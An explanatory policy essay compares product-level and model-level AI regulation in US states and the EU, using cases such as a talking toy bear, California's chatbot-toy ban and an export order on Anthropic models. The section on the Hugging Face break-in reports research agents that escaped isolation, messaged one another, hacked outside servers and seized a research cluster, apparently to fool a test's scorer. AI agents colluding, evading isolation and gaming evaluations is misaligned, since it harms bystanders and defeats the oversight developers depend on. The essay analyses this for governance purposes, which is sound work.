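# Does product-by-product AI regulation help or hinder the governance of general-purpose models?

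## What is the difference between regulating an AI product and regulating a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that companies build into many products. The best-known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can write computer code, hold a conversation, summarise a contract or mark an essay. Some laws govern a product or a use, such as a toy, a hiring tool or a medical device, whether or not a general-purpose model is involved. Other laws govern the model itself, or the company that trains it, whatever anyone later builds with it. Both kinds of law can apply to the same software, and people disagree about whether product laws make model laws easier or harder to pass and enforce.

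American states have been writing both kinds of rules. In autumn 2025, California enacted SB 53, its law on the most capable models. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) discussed it alongside state bills on mental health treatment, automated decisions and companion chatbots, which are designed or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship with a person.

### How one model reaches the public

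The chain starts with the developer, the company that trains the model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns an input into a useful output. The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the cost of training one at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted only five to ten American firms at that level.

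The developer then sells access, usually through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and receives the model's reply, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Some developers publish their weights instead, so anyone can run and alter a copy.

The customer is often a product maker, a company that builds something on top of the model. It writes system instructions, which the model receives before anything the user types and which set the model's role and limits. It adds a casing or a screen, perhaps a content filter and a memory of past conversations, and chooses whom to sell to. The deployer, last in the chain, is the organisation that uses the finished product on people, such as an employer or a clinic. Some chains have no deployer, as when a parent buys a toy. Some companies fill several roles. OpenAI, for example,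 trains models and also sells ChatGPT directly to the public.

Suppose four companies buy access to the same model from one developer and build different products with identical weights. The first puts the model inside a teddy bear that talks with small children. The second builds a companion app. The third makes a résumé screener that scores job applications, and the fourth makes a symptom checker that advises patients how soon to see a doctor.

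| What someone has to decide | Who decides it | How it plays out in the four products |
|---|---|---|
| Training and weights | Developer | The same for all four; none of the product makers can change them through an ordinary API |
| Terms of sale | Developer | The developer can forbid a use, for example toys for young children, and cut off a customer who breaks the terms |
| System instructions | Product maker | The bear gets a gentle character and a list of subjects to avoid; the screener gets a job description and a scoring scale |
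| Age checks | Product maker, as a rule | Pointless for the bear, whose users are children by design; central for the companion app |
| Final decision | Deployer or user | The employer decides whom to interview; the patient, or a clinician, decides what to do about the symptoms |

A fault in the model, the top row, can appear in every product built on it. If training has left the model with a tendency to agree with whatever users tell it, the bear could approve a child's dangerous idea, the companion app could deepen an unhealthy attachment, the screener could reward applicants who praise themselves, and the symptom checker could reassure a patient who ought to be in hospital. Each product maker can write instructions against the tendency, with uneven success, but only the model's developer can train it out. A sound model can also do harm because a product maker told it to keep lonely users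 talking as long as possible, and retraining the model would be a poor remedy for that.

Model developers, product companies and the organizations that use AI each hold different information. The developer knows how it trained the model but may not know that a four-year-old is talking to it through a toy. The toy company knows its buyers but has never seen the training data. When an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, only the employer can see whom it turned away. Even strict penalties won't get regulators good information from a party that doesn't have it.

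### Product rules, model rules and developer rules

Legal writers sort AI laws by their trigger, the fact that makes a law apply to someone. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish use-based, model-based and entity-based regulation, which closely match rules for products, models and developers.

A product rule applies to an AI system because of what the system is sold or used for. For example, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act bar employers from using AI in hiring in ways that discriminate. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, groups those amendments with Colorado and California rules that apply based on how people use a system rather than how it was built. An employer that uses AI to screen résumés would have the same duty if the screener ran on a far simpler program.

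A rule for models applies because of a property of the model itself, such as the number of operations used to train it. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties, though it may try to rebut the presumption.

A developer rule applies to a company because it trains frontier models, regardless of what products result. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's owners, offices and contact people, but does not describe any model.

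Older industries offer parallels for the last two ideas. American law regulates medicines largely drug by drug, but it regulates banks and insurers largely firm by firm, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI resembles banking. Their sample statute would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year researching and developing advanced general-purpose AI.

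Real statutes mix the types. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models, and therefore frontier developers. Developers above a second threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, face the strictest duties. Some duties apply to the model, such as publishing a transparency report with each new release. Others apply to the company, such as protecting whistleblowers and regularly summarizing the catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. Earlier the same year, Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this combination of a model-based trigger and company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step.

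The teddy bear company falls outside these frontier laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies which only use, host or build applications on other firms' models, including through an API, are not frontier developers in New York. A toy company that lightly retrained the model would probably stay outside too, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself has used. Frontier laws can still affect such firms indirectly. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* (2025), Peltz and Lawrence expected the act to affect most New York businesses through the checks they run on their suppliers.

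The word "deploy" can cause confusion because SB 53 and product law use it differently. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use or combine with other software, so selling API access to the toy company counts as deployment. In product law, the deployer is usually the organization that uses the product, such as an employer or a clinic.

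### The laws on frontier models

A frontier law is a statute made of model rules, developer rules or both and aimed at catastrophic risk. Three states have one, and the EU has a chapter that does similar work:

- California's SB 53, which DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) dates to 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
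- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the New York State Senate's codified text (2026), imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline.
- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out, is the first to mandate independent third-party safety audits.
- The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, with cybersecurity and reporting duties for models that pose systemic risk.

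The state laws share a template, down to the wording of their definitions. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A toy bear that tells a child where to find matches falls far short of this definition, as does a screening tool that turns away older applicants.

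Some software fits neither the product group nor the model group well. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that model-level regulation will not cover agentic systems such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork, which connect a model to tools so that it can operate a computer. This is slightly too strong for the state laws, which require a developer to report a critical safety incident involving its frontier model even if the model was running inside other software. But those laws set no standards for the other software, and a general assistant is also hard to place under any one product rule.

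### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can set a ceiling, which displaces state law outright, or a floor, which lets states be stricter. Suppose Congress required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, as California does. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but would have to accept the 15 days under a ceiling. States can also override local law. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has overridden local AI regulation as well.

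Congress has not yet displaced the states' AI laws. The main House bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July 2026 with a clause barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would have made the federal rules a ceiling on those subjects. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revision that would instead make them a floor, which states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of 29 November, the full text of the revision had not been published.

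The subjects a preemption clause covers matter as much as how high a standard it sets. Even the July version left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, so a state could have kept regulating the teddy bear while losing some of its power over the model inside. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 made no such distinction. Whether the executive branch can do anything similar alone is disputed. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

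### Two hypotheses

One argument that product rules help the governance of general-purpose models is that they build audit capacity, meaning the people, methods, standards and rights of access needed to check an AI system independently. No statute can create these overnight. A law on résumé screeners forces people to settle what an audit of an AI system consists of, who may perform it and what the auditor may see. A legislature can then borrow the answers for frontier models, and the firms that audited hiring tools can compete for the new audits. A lawsuit over a product such as a companion app may also reveal facts about the model's behaviour that its developer had kept private. Product rules also give a developer that wants toy companies and hospitals as customers a reason to fix the model for everyone.

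A traceable borrowing would confirm that product regulation helps govern general-purpose models. For example, a frontier law might adopt a definition or audit procedure from a product law, or a lab might retrain a model because a product regulator objected to a toy that used it. Copying among frontier laws is weaker evidence. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (June 2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said an earlier federal draft would turn leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into nationwide standards. This shows state law influencing federal proposals, but the duties fell on large frontier developers and closely resemble those in SB 53 and similar laws, so product laws, such as those on hiring, may have contributed nothing.

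Illinois will provide a fairly clean test of the hypothesis. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the enacted law, requires the yearly auditor to show competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. A firm that has only tested hiring tools for bias would not qualify on that record alone. If such firms hire the specialists and are among the first auditors in 2028, the hypothesis will gain considerable support. It will lose support if all the work goes to people with no background in product audits.

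The opposing hypothesis is that product rules hinder the governance of general-purpose models. When one model is used in four products, each under different rules in different states, its developer can receive dozens of sets of questions from customers, and staff who might have tested the model for dangerous capabilities answer them instead. The political argument is more serious. Many small state laws give industry a reason to seek, and Congress a reason to pass, one sweeping override, which may also remove the frontier laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Representative Scott Peters, in a statement from the Office of Congressman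 Jay Obernolte, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork".

The number of AI bills is weak evidence that product laws hinder the governance of general-purpose models, because a company can comply with many compatible laws more easily than with two that conflict. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is also weak evidence, because it rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Better evidence would be contradictory duties for the same model, company records of safety work displaced by compliance, or sponsors of a preemption bill who cite product laws as their reason but draft a clause broad enough to remove frontier laws too. Model rules can differ between states even without product laws. States with the same 10^26 threshold may count training compute differently,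 and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model could then be covered in one state and exempt in the next.

Both hypotheses could be partly right. Product rules might give auditors experience and also push Congress toward preemption. Timing would then matter a great deal, because auditors need years to learn the work, while a preemption statute can take effect at once.

Product laws and frontier-model laws might hardly affect each other. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, treats the domestic application of AI and the development of frontier systems as distinct objects of regulation, and complains that calls for comprehensive regulation confuse them. Maldonado would deliberately keep the two layers of regulation separate, with cross-references where they help. Evidence for this view would be frontier laws whose drafters took nothing from product law, and preemption bills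 whose sponsors would have written them even without product laws.

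## Which risks can product rules reach, and which can they not?

Some people who want to regulate AI at the point of use come close to believing that product rules can reach every serious risk, which would make frontier laws unnecessary. Their opponents think the worst risks never pass through a product. Both positions rest on several premises, some much stronger than others.

### The case for regulating use

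Supporters of product-by-product regulation point out that harm happens when someone uses a model. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, notes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no separate regime for making hammers. He adds that lawmakers left the internet's basic protocols alone and regulated the websites and browsers built on them. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so he had an interest in the answer. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, quoted in Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?*, makes a similar comparison with electric motors. A motor becomes an application once somebody puts it into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he argues that governments do better to regulate those applications.

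Ng relies on an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of a model. Suppose someone asks a model to find the flaws in a piece of software. The software's owner would want to fix them and a thief would want to exploit them, but the model receives the same words either way. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forcing a company to build safeguards into its model would stop serious criminals, who can "jailbreak" it, or get around those safeguards.

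The hammer comparison is weaker than it looks, because product liability law lets a carpenter sue the manufacturer if the head flies off and injures him. Florida also used product liability when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, in two of its ten counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point is stronger, and even people who want rules on developers accept most of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that safety often depends on the systems and processes around a model, but they expect the frontier developers to build and control the most important of those systems for the foreseeable future. The disagreement is therefore about who controls what surrounds the model. The toy company largely controls it when the model is in a teddy bear, but the developer largely controls it when the model runs on the developer's own servers,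 behind the developer's filters and monitoring.

The best argument for regulating the uses of AI rather than the models is that existing agencies already understand their subjects and existing laws already cover them. Perault lists fraud, civil rights, antitrust and unfair trade practices, and notes that none of these bodies of law has an exception for AI. Prosecutors may lack technical training, and agencies may need to share information better. But a labour agency knows what a fair hiring process looks like and a medical regulator can read a clinical trial, while a new AI office would have to learn both.

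Each agency sees only its own part of the problem, which the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, compares to the blind men and the elephant. The general knowledge and skill at explaining that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to a criminal, so nobody can remove the danger and keep the tutor. Leicht's view that product regulation has no way of making such a trade-off is too strong as a general claim, because drug regulators weigh benefits against side effects all the time. But a patient who takes a medicine usually gets both the benefit and the risk, and one agency reviews both. Leicht is right about the tutor, because its benefits go to pupils while the criminal's victims are somewhere else and are another agency's concern.

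Another premise is that models can be copied at almost no cost. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a rule on models binds only people willing to obey it, while a toy on a shop shelf is much easier to find. But training a frontier model is still very expensive, so for some months each new one exists only on the computers of a few companies. Easy copying is therefore a reason to act during those months rather than wait for the products. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules on the largest developers may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities later spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit to having no very good answer beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and they worry that limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty.

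Perault mainly worries that model rules would hurt small developers. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a start-up can't, so he argues that consumers would have fewer firms to choose from. This was a fair criticism of rules that depend on training compute alone, since compute gets cheaper and a fixed threshold covers smaller firms each year. Critics made the same point about SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, and legislators responded before the veto by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. The frontier laws that states have passed since Perault wrote in January 2025 largely address his objection by limiting their strictest duties to large developers.

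Rules on use can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and users of AI write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions had a "material impact" on access to things like loans, healthcare or jobs. The bill's definition of a decision included the small steps leading up to the final one, so an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business to illustrate this, although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that used AI. A large employer would still have had the problem, and they count at least a dozen states where legislators proposed the same framework. This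 is good evidence against very broad rules on consequential decisions, but we can infer little from it about a rule for toys.

### What rules on products leave out

Some dangerous traits develop during training, before a model is sold. Ball and Ramakrishnan give deception and misalignment (pursuing aims the developer did not intend) as examples. Users can seldom detect such traits and may be their victims. A rule addressed to users makes little sense if the fear is that a model will blackmail them.

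The best reply from those who favor regulating uses is that product makers can test what they buy. Car companies test the brakes their suppliers send them, and a toy company could refuse a model that flatters children into doing stupid things. Testing should work for faults that show up often, but it works much less well for a model that behaves during tests and misbehaves afterwards. A toy company that uses the model only through an API also can't inspect its weights.

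Product rules mostly miss other risks that arise inside the developer. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security systems. Leicht makes this point, as do Ball and Ramakrishnan, and it is their strongest. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for an exception. If a developer used its own unreleased model to trade on the financial markets, trading rules could catch some of the risk. But rules on how AI is used can't apply to a stolen training method until the thief builds something with it.

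Leicht adds that a developer in a desperate race might release an unsafe product anyway and accept the penalty. That is probably true, but a company willing to pay fines under a product law would be willing to pay them under SB 53 too, so this is not a reason to prefer either kind of rule.

Critics of product rules and critics of model certification both argue that nobody can predict how people will use a general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to product rules because legislators would have to list the risky uses in advance. A commentator in Fortune (2026) objects to certifying models before release because a regulator cannot test a model with tools that do not exist yet. The commentator would rather regulate consequential activities, as we already do with driving and medical practice, and keep evaluating AI systems after release. Unpredictability counts against one-off approval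 of both models and products.

Leicht also argues that AI agents, meaning models that work through long tasks with tools and little supervision, break the chain of responsibility that product law depends on. Many people may share one agent, or give it instructions so vague that it acts for nobody in particular. But the law has long assigned responsibility for things that act on their own, such as by holding employers responsible for their employees and owners for their dogs. Leicht has a better argument about strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. A developer that cannot predict what an agent will do cannot reduce its risk by taking care, so it may decide not to release the agent. Courts can avoid this by holding developers liable only if they were negligent.

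Leicht's last argument is about harms that no single product causes. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, the cause was millions of phones together with many apps and their recommendation algorithms, and a regulator examining the first iPhone would have found nothing to object to. Companion chatbots might turn out the same way. This looks like a gap in product regulation, but Leicht's own proposals don't fill it. He wants transparency duties, rules on large developers and policy on who controls compute and models, and none of these would reveal that companion apps, each harmless alone, were together making a generation lonely.

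Leicht acknowledges that his approach would allow some scams and job losses, and make some crimes easier to commit. He accepts these harms partly because he thinks politicians have limited political capital for AI, and product regulation that leads nowhere would use it up. This is a version of the claim that product rules hinder the governance of general-purpose models, but he gives no example of this happening. California's legislators managed to enact both SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots within weeks of each other in 2025.

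### Rules on conduct, and the surveillance objection

In May 2024, a year before his paper with Ramakrishnan, Dean Ball drew a distinction that much of this debate ignores. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* separated rules on models, rules on uses and rules on conduct. A conduct rule forbids an act whatever tool is used, so fraud is illegal with or without a computer. Ball preferred conduct rules, updated where AI enables a new crime.

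During the demonstration, an OpenAI researcher asked GPT-4o to guess his mood from his face. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A teacher may lawfully judge a pupil's mood by looking at them, and Ball saw no obvious reason to treat the software differently. One reason is that software can watch every pupil all day and keep a record. The example shows how a rule about uses can cover a general-purpose model that nobody designed for the prohibited use.

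Ball's distinction between use and conduct also matters for reading Perault. Perault's title is about use, but the paper mostly recommends addressing conduct by enforcing the laws on fraud and discrimination and training prosecutors to do it. That is an argument against model rules, but it doesn't support a special statute for résumé screeners either. Most of the state product laws in this debate are use rules in Ball's sense.

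Ball was answering the economist Samuel Hammond and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Hammond had written that regulating by use often ends up far broader than regulating the technology. Mowshowitz went further, warning that the authorities would need to check on everyone's use of everything, which would naturally end in "universal surveillance." He wrote that if the laboratory deals with the problem instead, "then you are free." Ball replied that they had confused use with conduct. A comment under the post, evidently Hammond's, agreed that conduct rules are better than the EU's approach but pointed out that they are also broad and do not address the case for using compute to single out frontier laboratories for oversight.

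Whether a use rule needs surveillance depends on whom it binds. An inspector can enforce a rule on talking toys by buying one and talking to it, without listening in on any children. But to stop people from using chatbots to plan a biological attack, someone has to look at conversations. This is still true when the duty falls on the developer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days so that it can study and block jailbreaks, and it admits that the policy has hurt its standing with customers. Mowshowitz is right that fewer people have to fill in forms, but a company now does the monitoring instead of the state.

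### Six risks, and who answers for each

The table applies these arguments to six risks. "Before" means a rule can prevent the harm by setting conditions in advance, and "after" means it mainly punishes or compensates for harm that has already happened.

| Risk | Does a product rule apply? | On whom? | Before or after the harm? | What else can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toy tells a child something dangerous | Yes, where a law covers talking toys or chatbots | The toy company or the shop | Before, if the law sets conditions for sale; otherwise after | Lawsuits against the developer, after |
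| A screening tool ranks applicants unfairly | Yes | Mostly the employer | Mostly after, when someone complains; before, if the law demands an audit | General discrimination law, after |
| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice | Yes, if the company sells it for a medical purpose; often no, if it is a general assistant | The product maker | Before, for a medical device that needs clearance | Consumer protection and product liability law, after |
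| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Hardly | Whoever made the product the attacker chose | Too late in practice | Frontier laws on the developer, before; criminal law on the attacker, after |
| Someone steals a model's weights | No | Nobody | Neither | Frontier laws on the developer, before; criminal law on the thief, after |
| A model used only inside its developer causes harm | No | Nobody | Neither | Frontier laws, before; general law on the developer, after |

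Product rules may cover only some medical advice. Two people can ask the same model the same question about chest pain, one through a symptom checker and the other through a general chatbot, and only the symptom checker may count as a medical product. General law can fill some of the gap. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states have sued OpenAI, with allegations that include dangerous medical advice. But a lawsuit does more to protect future patients than to help those already harmed.

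For toys, hiring tools and medical advice, acting after the harm is often tolerable, because the harms come one at a time and a regulator can learn from the first unsafe toy before the company sells ten thousand more. Regulators don't get that chance with a biological attack. An attacker can also easily avoid a product rule by choosing among thousands of products or buying plain API access. Because an attacker needs physical materials as well as advice, the use camp's best reply is to regulate a different product, by requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen what customers ask for. This would help even against attackers who never use AI, but it covers only one route to an attack and gives the developer no reason to find out what its model can do.

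Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or terms of sale. Product rules assume a seller or user whom the authorities can find, which a foreign intelligence service is not. SB 53 does apply to the developer, since it requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how it secures unreleased weights. But each company writes its own plan, and the law sets no minimum security standard.

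### The break-in at Hugging Face

The case in the last row of the table occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The main one was a research model that the company never intended to release. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

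According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Days later they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. It quarantined the research model's weights, delayed training runs and called the incident a "warning shot". According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company also paused some aspects of training for two weeks.

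No rule on consumer products could have applied, because the research model had no buyers and Hugging Face was a bystander. Rules that assess one model at a time also fit badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan had asked in 2025 whether hundreds of smaller models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things together that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have managed alone. OpenAI also failed internally. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for one another, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant, and the tests resumed. A rule on how the developer handles warnings might have revealed this failure, but examining the model would not have.

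The events of July, however, give little support to Leicht's worry about broken chains of responsibility. Hundreds of agents did things nobody told them to do, but it is still clear who launched them and on whose computers.

Supporters of regulating AI by use can fairly say that existing law covers the incident. Breaking into someone's computers is illegal with any tool, and in November California sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, 2026). The legal response came after the harm, which was modest this time.

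Frontier laws also fell short. SB 53 had been in force for six months, and it obliges large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but its duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and whether fooling a test's scorer qualifies could be disputed. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the scope of the EU AI Act's reporting duty is also uncertain, and OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, that involved the software package service RubyGems.

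Outsiders know as much as they do because OpenAI gave three investigators access that neither product law nor frontier law provided. The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at the company, took no payment from it and read transcripts that it chose to share. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

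### The order on Anthropic's models

A month before the break-in, the federal government had acted directly on two models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening, presumably because it could not tell which of them were Americans. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the department had used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners.

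The reasons for the order are less certain, because the government did not publish it. The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used this power to send letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China. An order covering all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented.

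Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to the company, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which other companies' models could do without a jailbreak. No official has published another account. If Anthropic's is accurate, the government had run into the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because defenders make the same request every day.

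The order was in effect a model rule, since it named two models, and it shows the strengths and weaknesses of regulating at that level. If the fear was that foreign hackers would use Fable 5 to attack American computers, a product rule would not have helped, because the hackers would not be buying a toy or a hiring tool. One letter to one company worked within hours, but it also cut off every harmless use of a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A teddy bear running on Fable 5 would have stopped talking that evening until its maker switched to another model, even though the toy company had done nothing wrong. For Perault's side of the argument, the order is a strong example of how many harmless uses a rule on models can block.

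Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. SB 53 doesn't grant that power, and the FRONTIER Act had not passed by the end of November. Just Security warned that without wider safety regulation, the Commerce Department may only be able to send more private letters to individual companies, leaving the public to guess at the threat.

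## How far do toy and chatbot rules affect the model underneath?

Toy and chatbot laws bind the companies that provide a model to users, and the model changes only if one of those companies has both the power and a reason to change it. These laws can't shut down a model the way the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did.

Rules for toys and chatbots can affect more than those products in several ways. A developer worried about its customers' legal trouble can tighten the usage policy that every API customer accepts, or cut off customers who break it. A product maker can check users' ages and run the model with different instructions and filters for children. None of this changes the model's weights. A developer can also retrain the model to treat children differently, and every product that uses the new version then inherits some of the change. A company that finds it too expensive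 to run separate versions for children and adults, or for California and Texas, may give everybody the strict one. Only retraining and the single strict version do much for people the law doesn't cover.

### The Kumma bear

In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, published tests of four toys that talk with children. Three of them ran on some version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to *SB 867* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators. The least reliable was Kumma, a stuffed bear built on GPT-4o by the Singapore company FoloToy. It told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When a researcher asked how to light a match, it began with "safety first, little buddy", gave the steps and warned never to play with matches alone. It also explained several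 sexual kinks and asked the researcher which would be the most fun to explore.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy. In a statement to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI cited its usage policies, which apply to every developer on its API and forbid using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only its Kumma teddy bear, but Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported that it then suspended sales of all its products and began auditing their safety.

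A consumer group found the problem, and OpenAI dealt with it under a private contract, faster than any statute would have allowed. But OpenAI acted only after PIRG had published, even though it told Fox Business that it monitors its API customers. OpenAI also decides how strict its terms are. The committee's staff noted that OpenAI does not permit children under 13 to use its models, and asked how toymakers could market toys built on them for three-year-olds. Read literally, that rule would have cut off all three toys, however well they behaved. OpenAI was also entering a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers, so it had a commercial interest in how it interpreted its own rules.

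A toy regulator probably could not have had authority over the model. California's toy statute dealt with toxic substances, and the state's first chatbot law, SB 243, was not yet in force. PIRG described AI toys as "still practically unregulated". A regulator with full powers over toys could have ordered FoloToy to stop selling the bear, which the company did anyway, but it would have had no authority over GPT-4o or OpenAI's terms.

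GPT-4o probably did not need changing either. Most of what Kumma said about kink was bland talk about communication and consent, which would be unremarkable in a chatbot for adults. FoloToy's mistake was to put a model suited to adults in a small child's toy without adequate filters. Two other toys that ran on OpenAI's models did better than Kumma in tests, which supports this view, though they may have used different versions. The Kumma case is therefore a good reason to regulate toys, but it does little to show that toy rules improve models.

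### California's ban on chatbot toys

California's legislators responded with a temporary ban. According to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), SB 867 passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate without opposition, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Until 1 January 2031, nobody may make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or offer one to a shop. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) show that legislators narrowed the definition of a toy from products for children under 18 to those for children under 16. The California Retailers Association had asked that shops be liable only if they knowingly broke the rule, but the final text contains no such condition.

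The ban applies regardless of a toy's safeguards. *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), testimony from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called the ban overly broad and warned that it would discourage investment and deny children useful technology. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wanted time for experts to write safety standards. That aim is reasonable, but the bill doesn't assign anyone to write them.

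Under the ban, a toy company could not sell a toy bear containing a companion chatbot in California before 2031, even if the underlying model were demonstrably safe for four-year-olds. A rule that set conditions for sale would have given toymakers a reason to demand such a model and developers a reason to build it. Instead, a toymaker might do better to remove the bear's memory and argue that it can no longer "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", as the definition of a companion chatbot requires. That would change the toy but not the model's weights.

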